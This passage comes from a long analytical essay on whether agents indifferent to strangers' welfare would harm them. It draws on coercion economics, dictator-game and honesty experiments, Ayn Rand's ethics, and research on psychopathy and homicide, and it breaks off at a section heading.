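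In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) show how both accounts can be right. The employer in their model gives the worker's welfare no weight. He can spend money on what they call "guns", which may be armed guards, confiscated identity papers or a court that favours him. If the worker's best option elsewhere is worth ū and the employer has g guns, refusing the job leaves the worker with ū − g. The employer pays a wage when the work succeeds, and threats let him offer a lower one.

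Suppose that threats costing the employer 10 let him cut this wage by 15. If the worker succeeds 80% of the time, the employer saves 12 on average, which is more than the threats cost. If the worker succeeds half the time, the employer saves only 7.5, which is less. Because effort makes success more likely, employers use more force on workers from whom they want more effort. When workers have better options elsewhere, effort costs the employer more, so he asks for less of it and gains less from threats.

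A shortage of workers encourages coercion by raising the price of what they produce, but also discourages it by improving their options elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion increases only if the price effect is larger than the effect on workers' options. They suggest that a larger price effect may explain why forced labour increased in eastern Europe as populations fell.

In their model, being useful does not keep a worker safe. More productive employers use more force, and a worker has reason to avoid learning skills that would make him more valuable to the employer he is stuck with. Having somewhere else to go does protect him. *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman 2010) makes a similar argument about rebel groups. Capable people know they have good options and run away if coerced, so only less able people can be tricked or threatened into fighting.

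People who produce very little may also avoid being enslaved. Olson argues that hunter-gatherers have little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives produce too little beyond their own food to be worth guarding. He cites a survey of ethnographic accounts in which slaves were almost absent from the simplest societies and common in more advanced agricultural ones. But if a captive isn't worth guarding, an indifferent captor also has no economic reason to keep him alive.

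### A stranger who refuses to deal

In the dark-alley commenter's example, the stranger refuses all dealings with a psychopath, which rules out trade and most kinds of fraud. But a strong enough agent can threaten, tax or enslave him without his agreement. The commenter is right if the agent can't get anything out of him by force either and has nothing better to do elsewhere, because V falls to zero only under those conditions.

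This can't be the usual case, because someone who can safely kill a man for $50 can usually take the $50 without killing him. V is then also about $50, so the stabbing is wasted effort. The commenter seems to have allowed for this, saying that stabbing was just a simple example and that there are other ways to hurt people. Killing would be the better option if it were easier than robbery, for example if the man would fight for his wallet but the robber could shoot him from a distance.

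If there is some risk of punishment, the robber may have a stronger reason to kill, because the victim is a witness. Suppose he is stealing $5,000 and, if he lets the victim live, has a 1 in 100 chance of a punishment as bad as losing $100,000. He then expects to lose $1,000. If he kills the victim, his chance of being caught falls to 1 in 2,000, and even with a punishment as bad as losing $1 million he expects to lose only $500, so an indifferent robber would kill. If the police solved enough murders to raise a killer's chance of being caught to 1 in 200, he would expect to lose $5,000 by killing and would leave the victim alive.

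A stranger who won't deal with the agent may still benefit it indirectly, by working and by trading with others. For most agents this benefit is tiny. Olson observes that a typical member of a society of a million people gets only about a millionth of the gain from something that benefits everyone. If the stranger would add $1 million to the society's income over his lifetime, an ordinary member's share is $1, which is less than the $50 that member could take by killing him. A ruler who collects a third of all income would lose about $333,000 if the stranger died, and can tax him even if he refuses to deal with the ruler.

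### Which harms better alternatives prevent

An alternative to killing can save someone's life if the agent gains more from it and it requires the victim to stay alive. In the valley, both trade and slavery meet these conditions. The farmer is protected from every kind of serious harm only if the agent gains more from an option that leaves the farmer free and unhurt than from killing or enslaving him.

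Making the farmer more productive doesn't ensure this. If his land yielded twice as much and a captive could still grow 90% of the harvest, enslaving him would bring the armed man 1,300 sacks over the ten years instead of 400. Killing him and taking the same store would still bring only 30. The farmer would be in even less danger of murder but much more attractive to a slaver.

The farmer would benefit more if captives were harder to hold. At the original harvest, if guarding him took 30 sacks a year instead of 15, slavery would bring only 250, and the armed man would prefer to tax him. For the armed man to prefer trade, the farmer would also need a way to avoid the tax, perhaps by moving to another valley.

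Better alternatives can therefore explain why indifferent people rarely murder strangers, but the low number of murders doesn't show that they rarely do serious harm. We would also have to count the people they hold in bondage. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an estimate, published in 2009, of more than 12.3 million forced labourers worldwide. Nobody knows how many of the people who profited from this labour gave the labourers' welfare no weight, and some may have given it a positive weight too small to change what they did.

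## What holds people back when nobody can punish them

Economists can put two strangers in separate rooms to remove most of the dangers that would deter an indifferent agent. If the strangers never meet or learn each other's names, neither can retaliate, and no law forbids them to be selfish. If people still hold back, either they give the stranger's welfare some weight or something else restrains them.

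### Giving money to strangers

The usual experiment is the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides some money with a stranger who has no say. A dictator who gives no weight to the stranger's welfare keeps everything. In *Dictator games* (2011), Christoph Engel pooled results from more than a hundred papers. On average, dictators gave away a little over a quarter of the money, but more than a third of them gave nothing.

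Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the cost of giving. In each choice, their 176 subjects, all economics students, divided 40 to 100 tokens, mostly worth a few dollars in total, between themselves and a stranger. Giving the stranger a dollar cost the subject $3 in one choice and only 33 cents in another. Forty subjects (22.7%) always kept everything. Another 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave the tokens to whichever person would get more money for them, as someone with a weight of 1 would. The remaining 100 followed none of these patterns exactly. When Andreoni and Miller matched each of them to the nearest pattern, the selfish group grew to 47.2% of all subjects.

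The 40 subjects who never gave anything may still have had a weight above zero. In the sum x + w · y, a dictator gives only if the weight is larger than the price of giving a dollar. The lowest price was 33 cents for most subjects and 25 cents for the rest, so someone with a weight of 0.2 would have given nothing. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person with that weight wouldn't kill a stranger for less than $2 million. Andreoni and Miller's results therefore can't distinguish this person from someone with a weight of zero, who would kill for $50.

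The experiment is better at detecting spite. The last 34 subjects also decided how much all the tokens were worth, up to 10 cents each. In one case the subject held 10 tokens and the stranger held 130. An indifferent subject would choose 10 cents, because that earns the most. Each cent off the value costs the subject 10 cents and the stranger $1.30, so anyone who gives the stranger's welfare a weight below about −0.08 should cut the value to zero. Seven of the 34 cut the value, but only one cut it to zero. Levine's estimates imply that nearly three quarters of people give an average stranger a weight that low. People may be less spiteful here than in the ultimatum game because nobody has made them an insulting offer.

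Economists disagree about whether a purely selfish type exists. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, sorted their subjects into three types and found no purely selfish one. Two types gave other people's payoffs a positive weight, one much smaller than the other. According to the paper, the third type put a large negative weight on the payoffs of people who were ahead of them and otherwise behaved selfishly, so someone of this type would be indifferent to a poorer stranger and spiteful to a richer one.

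But Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, did find a "predominantly selfish" type in four datasets, alongside an altruistic type and one that dislikes inequality. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, since someone who gives a small positive weight to others' welfare could count as moderately altruistic in one study and predominantly selfish in another. Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024) also point out, in *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools*, that most of the evidence comes from students.

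### Letting dictators take

In the standard dictator game, dictators can only keep money or give it away, so the most selfish thing they can do is fail to help. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, also let some dictators take the other player's money. Everyone started with $5, and each dictator got another $5. When students at the University of Maryland could only give, 71% gave something. When they could also take $1, 35% gave. When they could take up to $5, only 10% gave, and at least half took $4.50 or more.

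This is hard to explain with a fixed weight on the recipient's welfare. If a dictator gives away $1 that he could have kept, and cares only about how much he and the recipient end up with, he must prefer that split to keeping the dollar. On the usual assumptions about preferences, he should prefer it even more strongly to taking money from the recipient, so being allowed to take shouldn't change what he does.

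Engel's study found no significant effect of allowing dictators to take. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) checked Engel's analysis and found that this was the only important result that did not hold up. Two later experiments also support List. Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, tested Danish adults aged 21 to 84 online, with about $50 for each pair to divide. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, tested students in Brno, Czech Republic, who divided €20.

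| Experiment | Most a dictator could take | Gave when they could only give | Gave when they could also take |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, small taking option | $1 | 71% | 35% |
| List, large taking option | $5 | 71% | 10% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | about $17 | 74% | 34% |
| Abraham and Krčál | €3 | 64% | 42% |

The fall in Brno just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, in a comparison of only 71 dictators. Abraham and Krčál also found that the most selfish group hardly changed in size. When dictators could only give, 36% gave nothing, and when they could take up to €3, 32% took all of it. About a third of the dictators therefore went as far as the experimenters allowed, whether that meant failing to help or making the other person worse off.

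List ran one more version, in which both students first earned the money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour. Only 28% of dictators then took anything, while 66% neither gave nor took and 6% gave. Their restraint looks more like respect for property than concern for the stranger's welfare, which should have led more of them to give.

Cappelen and colleagues didn't find the same restraint. When their subjects had worked for the money, dictators took about as much as when it was a windfall. The procedure may explain the difference. List's students kept separate wages, while Cappelen's team pooled two equal earnings and provisionally assigned two thirds of the total to the dictator, which may have made the recipient's share look less like property.

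List suggests that selfish behaviour carries a moral cost. If that cost is a fixed sum, a dictator will take the money when the amount on offer exceeds it. Nearly twice as many dictators took the maximum when it was $5 as when it was $1. On this reading, far more of them had a moral cost below $5 than below $1.

### Who might still be judging

Subjects in a laboratory are less hidden than someone wearing the ring of Gyges. They are anonymous to each other, but they may care what the experimenter thinks, or what a stranger will think of an unknown person who gave nothing. Some experimenters therefore use a double-blind procedure, so that they can't find out who made which choice. Andreoni and Miller mention two experiments of this kind, in which dictators gave away 9.2% and 15% of their money on average. Their own subjects gave 23% when giving the stranger a dollar cost them a dollar.

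The Danish experiment was also double-blind, and nobody stood in the room, but dictators who could only give still gave away 29% of what they were free to transfer. This casts doubt on the idea that half of generosity is for show.

Hiding dictators' names also doesn't stop them from thinking about what the other person expects. When Abraham and Krčál asked about this, dictators thought recipients expected to receive about €1 if dictators could only give, but to lose about 70 cents if dictators could take. Perhaps many people in the standard game give because they think a stranger expects money, and feel free to stop when they think he doesn't.

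In *What you don't know won't hurt me* (2006), Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes gave dictators $10 to divide with another person, then offered to let them leave with $9 instead. If they left, the other person would never learn that there had been a game. A substantial minority took the $9, giving up a dollar so that nobody would be disappointed in them. No weight on the other person's welfare can explain that choice, because a dictator who stayed could have kept all $10 with the other person no worse off, or kept $9 and given the other person $1.

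Generosity in the laboratory is therefore a poor measure of how much people care about strangers, and many people probably give strangers' welfare less weight than their gifts suggest. Subjects may also judge themselves, and no experimental procedure can prevent that.

### Electric shocks and saved lives

Losing $5 in an experiment does nobody serious harm. Experimenters can't ethically let anyone be maimed, but some have used pain. Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (*What we say and what we do*, 2012) gave each subject £20 to keep or spend, a little at a time, on weakening painful electric shocks they believed another person was receiving. People who only imagined the choice expected to spend much more of the money than people who faced it actually spent. So we should be wary of what people say they would do when nobody can punish them, including people who say they would be kind.

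In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014), Molly Crockett and colleagues had subjects choose between a larger sum of money with more electric shocks and a smaller sum with fewer. The subject always received the money, but the shocks went either to the subject or to an anonymous stranger. Most subjects would choose more shocks for enough money, but on average they demanded more money for each shock to the stranger than for each shock to themselves. Crockett's group has since found the same pattern in further experiments.

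As a weight, this would be above 1, meaning that people care more about a stranger than about themselves. That is hard to believe given the results of dictator games. Crockett and colleagues suggested that people are unsure how much a shock hurts someone else, and that they dislike being responsible for it. This dislike of responsibility may also help explain why FeldmanHall's subjects were less kind. In her experiment the shock would go ahead at full strength unless the subject paid to weaken it, so a subject who kept the money could think of this as failing to help. Crockett's subjects could earn more by choosing more pain for someone, which is closer to doing harm for profit.

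In *Delayed negative effects of prosocial spending on happiness* (2020), Armin Falk and Thomas Graeber offered people a choice between €100 for themselves and a €350 donation to treat tuberculosis in India, which the researchers estimated would save one person's life. Many chose the €100.

If a life is valued at €10 million, anyone who takes the €100 gives the patient's welfare a weight below 0.00001. If they think the donation has only a 1 in 10 chance of saving anyone, the weight is still below 0.0001. Weights this low are also common outside the laboratory. Charity evaluators estimate that some health programmes save a life for a few thousand dollars. Someone who believes this and spends a spare $5,000 on a holiday instead gives the welfare of the person they could have saved a weight below 0.0005.

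The weighted sum treats harming someone the same as failing to help them. If the weight these people give to others' welfare were their only restraint, the first would kill a stranger for €100 when there was no risk of punishment, and the man with the holiday would do it for $5,000. No experimenter could test this, but hardly anyone who knows such people believes it. Either the estimates of their weights are badly wrong, or ordinary people have some other restraint on doing harm.

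### A cost for doing harm oneself

We can add that restraint to the rule for when an agent does harm. Let c be a fixed cost, in the same units as the agent's payoff, that the agent attaches to harming someone by its own act. The agent then does the harm only if

G − pS − R − V > wH + c

When the weight is zero, the term wH disappears but c remains. The killer in the dark alley stands to gain $50, faces no risk and has no better option, so any c above $50 will stop him, even though he cares nothing for his victim. An heir who could gain $5 million just as safely will kill unless c is above $5 million. If c is infinite, the agent follows an absolute ban and will not kill for any gain.

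Giving weight to others' welfare and attaching a fixed cost to harming them can have the same effect in one situation and different effects in others. Suppose Ann gives every stranger a weight of 0.001 and has no rule against harming. Ben gives strangers zero weight but attaches a cost of $10,000 to any harm he does. A stranger's life is valued at $10 million and a broken finger at $10,000, and neither Ann nor Ben faces any danger.

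| | Ann (weight 0.001, no rule) | Ben (weight zero, c = $10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Kills one stranger for | more than $10,000 | more than $10,000 |
| Kills ten strangers with one bomb for | more than $100,000 | more than $10,000 |
| Breaks a stranger's finger for | more than $10 | more than $10,000 |
| Would pay to save a stranger's life | up to $10,000 | nothing |
| Kills one stranger to save five, for no gain | yes | no |

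If we knew only that Ann and Ben had both turned down $9,000 to kill a stranger, we couldn't tell them apart. We could change the number of victims, which matters to Ann but not to Ben. We could also compare what each would do to avoid harming someone with what each would do to help someone, since only Ann treats the two alike.

The number of victims is the less reliable test. Ben minds breaking a finger as much as blowing up ten people, which is absurd. A more believable rule would make an agent more reluctant to do worse harm. If that reluctance rose in exact proportion to the harm, it would work like a second weight that applied only to harm the agent does itself. Crockett's subjects behaved rather like this, since they wanted more money for more shocks. Someone with such a rule would care about the number of victims, but would still give up nothing to save a stranger.

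People can also ignore the number of victims without following any rule. William Desvousges and colleagues (1992) asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in ponds of oil, and the average answers were nearly the same. A rule against doing harm can't explain this, because these people weren't harming any birds. They probably pictured a single oily bird and based their answer on that.

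Comparing harm with failure to help gives clearer results, at least when people answer questions about imaginary cases. Most people would refuse to let the surgeon kill one patient for his organs, which suggests that they have something like Ben's rule. But people's real choices don't always match their answers. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) told students that a shock was about to hit five mice unless they pressed a button, which would send it to a single mouse instead. (No mouse was shocked.) Most students pressed the button, a higher proportion than among students who only imagined the choice. A student with Ben's rule and no concern for mice would not have pressed it. Still, many people who would redirect a shock to a mouse would refuse to cut up a patient.

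### Sympathy, commitment and guilt

The economist Amartya Sen drew a related distinction between sympathy and commitment in *Rational Fools* (1977). If hearing about somebody's torture makes you sick, and you try to stop it, you are acting from sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you are acting from commitment. Sen thought acting from sympathy was in one important sense egoistic, because you are partly relieving your own distress. Commitment can lead you to choose something you know will leave you worse off.

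Sen distinguishes between motives, while the tests above distinguish between patterns of choice, so his distinction doesn't quite match the one between a weight and a rule. Someone committed to ending torture, for example, may work harder the more victims there are, exactly as if he gave each of them a positive weight. But a person who keeps a rule against harming others when it costs him a fortune, and who gets no comfort from keeping it, is acting from commitment in Sen's sense.

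Guilt is harder to place. Caporael, Dawes and colleagues (1989) argue in *Selfishness examined* that anyone who acts for a clear conscience has an egoistic incentive, just as someone who acts for money does. On that view, someone who doesn't kill because guilt would ruin his sleep is protecting his own payoff, and we could subtract the guilt from his gain G instead of adding c.

The inequality is the same for both kinds of people, but they would behave differently if they could buy a pill that removed guilt. Suppose the pill costs $1 and Ben's $10,000 is only the guilt he expects to feel. He would take the pill and then kill the man in the alley for his $50. If Ben instead refuses to kill because he thinks it is wrong, he has no use for the pill. No such pill exists, but people have other ways to avoid guilt, such as drinking or persuading themselves that the victim deserved it. Expected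 guilt alone is therefore a less secure restraint than its size suggests.

Caporael and colleagues didn't think incentives of this or any other kind explained why people cooperate. In their experiments, each member of a group of strangers chose once, anonymously, whether to give up money towards a bonus that everyone would get if enough people contributed. Only those who kept their money gave selfish reasons for their choice. People contributed at high rates if the group could talk first. Caporael and colleagues concluded that humans evolved to care about belonging to groups. That may be true, but this motive would do little to protect a stranger in an alley, who belongs to no group with his attacker.

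### Rules that protect nobody in particular

If people will pay to follow a rule that doesn't benefit anyone, they must have some restraint apart from concern for others. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov tested this in *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016). Each subject guided a figure across a computer screen past a series of traffic lights. The instructions told them to wait for green, but nobody enforced this and there was no traffic. Many subjects waited even though every second cost them money.

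The subjects who waited longer also tended to give more in dictator games. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov took this as a sign that some apparent generosity is rule-following. If so, we should lower our estimates of how much ordinary people care about strangers and raise our estimates of how much rules restrain them. Rule-following might also explain why dictators give much less when they can also take, because the new option changes people's idea of what the rule is. Alternatively, the subjects who waited longer may have wanted to please the experimenter, who asked them to wait at the lights and then seemed to ask them to share.

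There is much more evidence about lying. In a typical experiment, a subject rolls a die in private and reports the number, and higher numbers earn more money. The experimenter can't know whether any one person lied, but can compare all the reports with what fair dice would produce. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

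Lying in these experiments usually takes money only from a research budget, so concern for the victim can't explain much of this honesty. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond concluded that people want to be honest and also want others to think they are honest. The wish to appear honest matters even though nobody can prove that a given report was false, because people know that reporting the highest number looks suspicious.

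These studies give good reason to believe that c is above zero for many people, but they don't show that it is large. Subjects who obeyed the traffic lights lost only a few euros, and most of the dice experiments paid a few dollars. Abeler and his co-authors found that higher pay made little difference to lying, but no one has offered subjects $5 million to misreport a roll. A rule against murder is presumably much stronger than a rule about traffic lights on a screen. No one knows how much stronger, and some people might break even that rule for enough money.

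### Ayn Rand's heroes

In Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), John Galt and his friends claim to live by such a rule. They swear never to live for the sake of another person, or to ask another person to live for theirs. The dark-alley commenter suspected that they refused to prey on others out of concern for them, but presented this concern as logic.

Rand would have denied this. In her essay *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961), she argued that people survive by thinking and producing, and that anyone who lives by force or fraud comes to depend on his victims and destroys himself. If she is right, harming others is never in a person's interest, and a perfectly selfish person needs no separate rule against it. Her critics answer with the "prudent predator", who works for a living but, like Hume's sensible knave, steals or cheats when he can get away with it. It is hard to see how one well-hidden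 theft would make him dependent on anyone. If Rand's argument fails for him, her heroes need some other reason not to harm strangers.

That reason could be a separate preference about their own conduct. An agent can coherently have a large c while giving others' welfare a weight of zero. A man can prefer not to be a thief without caring about the owner, just as he can prefer not to eat pork without caring about the pig. The people who waited at Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's traffic lights did not do so out of concern for pedestrians.

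The commenter could reply that nobody would *invent* a rule against harming unless they cared about the people it protects. That may well be true historically. Parents who love their children, and neighbours who fear one another, have good reasons to teach such a rule. But people often keep rules after losing the reasons for them, as some do with the dietary laws of a religion they no longer believe in. So someone could learn the rule from people who cared about others and still follow it without caring about others themselves.

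Rand's novels offer some evidence on whether her heroes are like this. In *Atlas Shrugged*, Dagny Taggart shoots a guard who stands between her and the imprisoned Galt, and Rand remarks that she would have hesitated to fire at an animal. The guard's life seems to count for almost nothing with her. On any other day, the heroes' rule against *starting* violence would have protected him, but in their eyes he lost that protection by helping to hold Galt captive. This supports the idea that their restraint comes from a rule separate from concern for others' welfare.

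In *The Ethics of Emergencies* (1963), though, Rand says that it is right to save a drowning stranger if the danger to oneself is minimal. Ben would have no reason to do so. Rand's ideal person must therefore give strangers a small positive weight, and she doesn't disguise this concern. The commenter is right that her heroes should care a little about others, but this concern is much too weak to explain their code. If a life is valued at $10 million, a hero who would ruin a $500 suit to save a drowning man, but give up nothing more, gives the man's welfare a weight of 0.00005, and without the rule he would kill the same man for $501.

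## Psychopathy as an approximate case of zero weight

Both sides of the LessWrong dispute cited psychopaths as evidence. One commenter pointed out that very few psychopaths murder people for spare change. The other expected a psychopath to hurt people in safer and more profitable ways, such as cheating them out of money. Both took psychopaths to be people who give others' welfare little or no weight. Psychologists don't measure that weight, so the strength of this evidence depends on how closely what they do measure corresponds to it.

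### What the checklist counts

The standard measure for offenders is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed through his work with prisoners. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, so totals run from 0 to 40. A score of 30 or more counts as psychopathy in North America. Britain and parts of Europe use a cutoff of 25 (Donaldson and Fido, 2026, *The Relationship Between Psychopathy and Homicide*).

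Eight of the items, called "the callous half" here for short, describe how someone feels about other people and treats them. They cover callousness and lack of remorse, but also superficial charm, lying and manipulation. Most of the rest, "the antisocial half", cover impulsiveness, irresponsibility, living off others and a history of misbehaviour. No item is specifically about fearlessness, though some other questionnaires measure it.

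Only four items are close to what we mean by a low weight: callousness, lack of remorse, shallow emotion and refusing to accept responsibility. The other sixteen are worth up to 32 points, so a person could pass the threshold of 30 without scoring on any of these four. An agent that cared about nobody but was patient, reliable and law-abiding would fall far short of the threshold, because the half that covers callousness is worth only 16 points. In practice, people who score high on one half tend to score high on the other, but a high score is still only a rough guide to how little someone cares.

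### How common psychopathy is

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies of people outside prisons and clinics, with 11,497 participants in total. Overall, 4.5% counted as psychopaths. The figure was 1.2% in studies that used Hare's checklist or its short version, and 5.4% in studies that used other methods, mostly self-report questionnaires. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%.

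Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, applied six definitions of psychopathy to the personality tests of 682 people and estimated a prevalence of about 0.55%, or roughly four people in the sample. Most of the definitions required three quarters of the relevant traits. Lowering that requirement to 60% tripled the estimate.

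These numbers differ so much partly because most studies treat psychopathy as a matter of degree. Researchers therefore have to choose a cutoff, and people just above it are hardly different from people just below it.

### Psychopaths among killers, and killers among psychopaths

*Psychopathic killers* (Fox and DeLisi, 2019) combined 29 samples totaling 2,603 homicide offenders. The offenders' average score on the psychopathy checklist was 21.2, compared with 5.2 among American adults, according to the University of South Florida's *What Makes a Murderer?*. The correlation between psychopathy and homicide was 0.68, very high for research of this kind.

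Most homicide offenders still do not meet the usual standard for psychopathy, a score of 30 or more. In Fox and DeLisi's analysis, 27.8% did. Gary Ridgway, one of the worst serial killers in American history, reportedly scored 22.

The dispute is over the reverse question of how many psychopaths kill. The United States had roughly 50 homicides a day when Fox and DeLisi published their work, or about 18,250 a year. If each homicide had one killer, and 27.8% of the killers were psychopaths, psychopaths committed about 5,070 of them. At a prevalence of 1.2%, the country's 260 million or so adults include about 3.1 million psychopaths. About 1 in 615 psychopaths would then kill someone in a given year, compared with about 1 in 19,500 other adults.

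At the same rate, about 1 in 12 psychopaths would kill someone over fifty years of adult life, if nobody killed twice. That is a minority, but too many to call "very few". But the result is sensitive to both percentages. The uncertainty range for the 1.2% is 0 to 3.7%, and Donaldson and Fido put the share of psychopaths among people convicted of homicide at 10 to 30%.

| Psychopaths among adults | Psychopaths among killers | Psychopaths who kill in a year | Psychopaths who kill in fifty years |
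|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 27.8% | 1 in 615 | 1 in 12 |
| 1.2% | 10% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 34 |
| 3.7% | 27.8% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 38 |
| 3.7% | 10% | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 105 |

If psychopaths make up less than 1.2% of the population but their share of killers is unchanged, each one poses a higher risk than the table shows for that share. The tested killers may also be unrepresentative. Some of Fox and DeLisi's samples consisted entirely of killers with psychosis or psychopathy, which could raise the average. But researchers mostly test killers whom the police have caught, so they would tend to miss anyone who planned a murder well.

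By any of these figures, most psychopaths never kill anyone. The homicides include killings for every motive, so murders for spare change must be rarer still. The commenter was right about this, and it is good evidence that callous people seldom kill under ordinary deterrence, but it doesn't show what they would do if they faced no risk of punishment.

### Past crimes in the score

Another problem with comparing psychopaths with other people is that the checklist counts past crimes. If we use a criminal record to decide who is a psychopath, we will naturally find that psychopaths commit more crimes. Three of the checklist's items are juvenile delinquency, breaking the terms of release from prison, and committing many types of crime. *Association between psychopathy and delinquency*, a meta-analysis of research on young people, calls this kind of overlap "criterion contamination".

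The overlap can't account for the whole difference between killers and other adults. The three items are worth at most 6 points. If every killer had the maximum score on them, removing them would lower the killers' average from 21.2 to 15.2, still about three times the average for American adults. Two more items concern poor self-control and bad behaviour in childhood. Removing all five would leave the killers' average at 11.2 or higher.

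But the overlap also affects items that don't mention crime. A rater who reads in the file that a man strangled his wife and then went out to dinner will probably score him as callous and lacking in remorse. The rating may well be correct, but it partly describes the murder it is supposed to explain.

Studies that score people first and then track their behaviour avoid this last difficulty. An early meta-analysis that Donaldson and Fido cite found that offenders with high scores were about three to five times as likely to commit another violent offence as offenders who weren't psychopaths. This figure is more trustworthy than the ratio of about 32 implied by the first row of the table, although it compares psychopaths with other offenders rather than with the public.

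Some psychologists would leave crime out of the definition of psychopathy. David Cooke and Christine Michie argued in 2001 that antisocial behaviour is a result of psychopathy rather than part of it. A definition like theirs would suit the LessWrong dispute better, since the dispute is about whether people who don't care about others go on to harm them.

### Callousness with impulsivity held fixed

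Even definitions of psychopathy that leave out criminal behavior usually include impulsivity, which can make people violent whatever weight they give to others' welfare. A man who loves his brother may still stab him in a drunken quarrel. To measure the effect of callousness alone, we need to compare people who are equally impulsive.

Patrick Kennealy, Jennifer Skeem and colleagues came close to this in a 2010 meta-analysis in *Psychological Assessment*, which covered more than 10,000 people. When each half of the checklist was adjusted for the other, the antisocial half predicted violence and the callous half added only a little. High scores on both halves together didn't predict more violence than the two separate effects combined, though one might expect that if callousness were especially dangerous in people who couldn't control themselves.

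This is the best evidence that indifference alone leads to little violence in ordinary life, but it probably understates the effect of indifference. The antisocial half includes a person's record as well as their impulsivity. If callousness made a boy violent at 15, and his record then predicts his violence at 30, comparing him only with men who have similar records hides most of the effect of his callousness.

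Other results suggest a larger role for callousness. Marc Swogger and colleagues studied 172 prisoners. *Psychopathological profiles of inmates convicted for femicide* reports that those who had been violent at home scored higher on the emotional part of the checklist but not clearly higher on psychopathy as a whole.

Callousness may also affect people's reasons for killing more than how often they kill. In a study by Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter that Donaldson and Fido describe, 93.3% of homicides by highly psychopathic offenders were instrumental, meaning that the killer planned them to achieve some goal, compared with 48.4% of homicides by offenders with low psychopathy scores. We would expect this pattern from indifferent agents, who would kill for a purpose and not out of rage. But the categories can overlap, since a fight may start in anger and end with one man killing the other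 to silence him as a witness.

### Psychopaths in economic games

Researchers can use games to observe what people do when exploiting a partner benefits them and carries no risk of prison. Mokros, Menner and colleagues (2008), in *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards*, tested psychopathic patients in high-security hospitals. Noll, Endrass and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths*, repeated the experiment with bank traders and described the original in detail.

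Each player imagined a water shortage lasting 40 days. Every day he could collect only his own ration or cheat by taking his neighbour's as well. He got 5 litres if neither cheated and 8 if only he did, which left the neighbour with none. If both cheated, each got 1. The neighbour was a computer program that cheated only after the player had cheated twice in a row.

| | Psychopathic patients (24) | Men from the general population (24) | Bank traders (28) |
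|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated at least once | 42% | 8% | 79% |
| Average number of days they cheated | 4.4 | 0.2 | 12.3 |
| Average litres for the player | 205 | 200 | 202 |
| Average litres for the neighbour | 181 | 199 | 148 |

The psychopathic patients exploited their neighbour more than ordinary men did, which left him 18 litres worse off and them 5 litres better off. But a shrewd player who was indifferent to the neighbour could have done much better, earning 263 litres by cheating every other day and on both of the last two days. More than half of the patients never cheated, even on the last day, when the neighbour could not retaliate. Cheating that day was worth 8 litres and not cheating was worth 5 + 5w, where w is the weight a player gives to the neighbour's welfare, so anyone with a weight below 0.6 had a reason to cheat.

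We shouldn't conclude that these patients cared deeply about a computer program. The water was imaginary too, and men in a secure hospital may want to look well behaved. The traders' results are another reason not to read much into the game. The traders did far more damage to their neighbour than the patients did, yet gained hardly more than the ordinary men. Noll and colleagues suggest that they were trying to win rather than to collect water. They also already knew the results of the earlier experiment when they played.

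*Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* (Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues, 2021) reports on games played in two Greek prisons with real money and real partners. In one game, a prisoner whose partner had trusted him could split €40 equally or keep €35 and leave the partner €5. Those who kept the €35 scored higher on a questionnaire about selfish and callous attitudes. Prisoners who refused to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma scored higher on both that questionnaire and a separate impulsivity scale. Even so, about two thirds of the trusted prisoners split the money equally, although anyone who considered only the two payoffs, and gave the partner's less weight than his own, would have kept the €35.

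Psychopathic offenders may also be sensitive to whether they will meet a partner again. In *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders*, both violent offenders and people outside prison cooperated more when they expected to play repeatedly with the same partner. Offenders with stronger psychopathic traits cooperated less than other offenders when they would play only once. An agent that cooperates for future profit would behave this way, though the researchers found no such link among people outside prison.

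*Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* (Kuper-Smith, Voulgaris and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring the weight directly. The researchers asked 35 German prisoners to divide €100 with a stranger and to make a series of similar choices. They found no significant link between generosity and scores on the psychopathy checklist, even for the half of the checklist that covers callousness. On average the prisoners gave away 41% of the money, much more than people usually give.

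We can't conclude from this study that psychopaths are as kind as anyone else. Only five of the prisoners scored 25 or more, and the study was too small to detect anything but a fairly strong correlation. The money was hypothetical, the men were in therapy that encouraged them to think of others, and the experimenter sat at the table while they answered. But the study shows how little direct evidence there is that a high checklist score means a weight near zero.

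### Callous people with clean records

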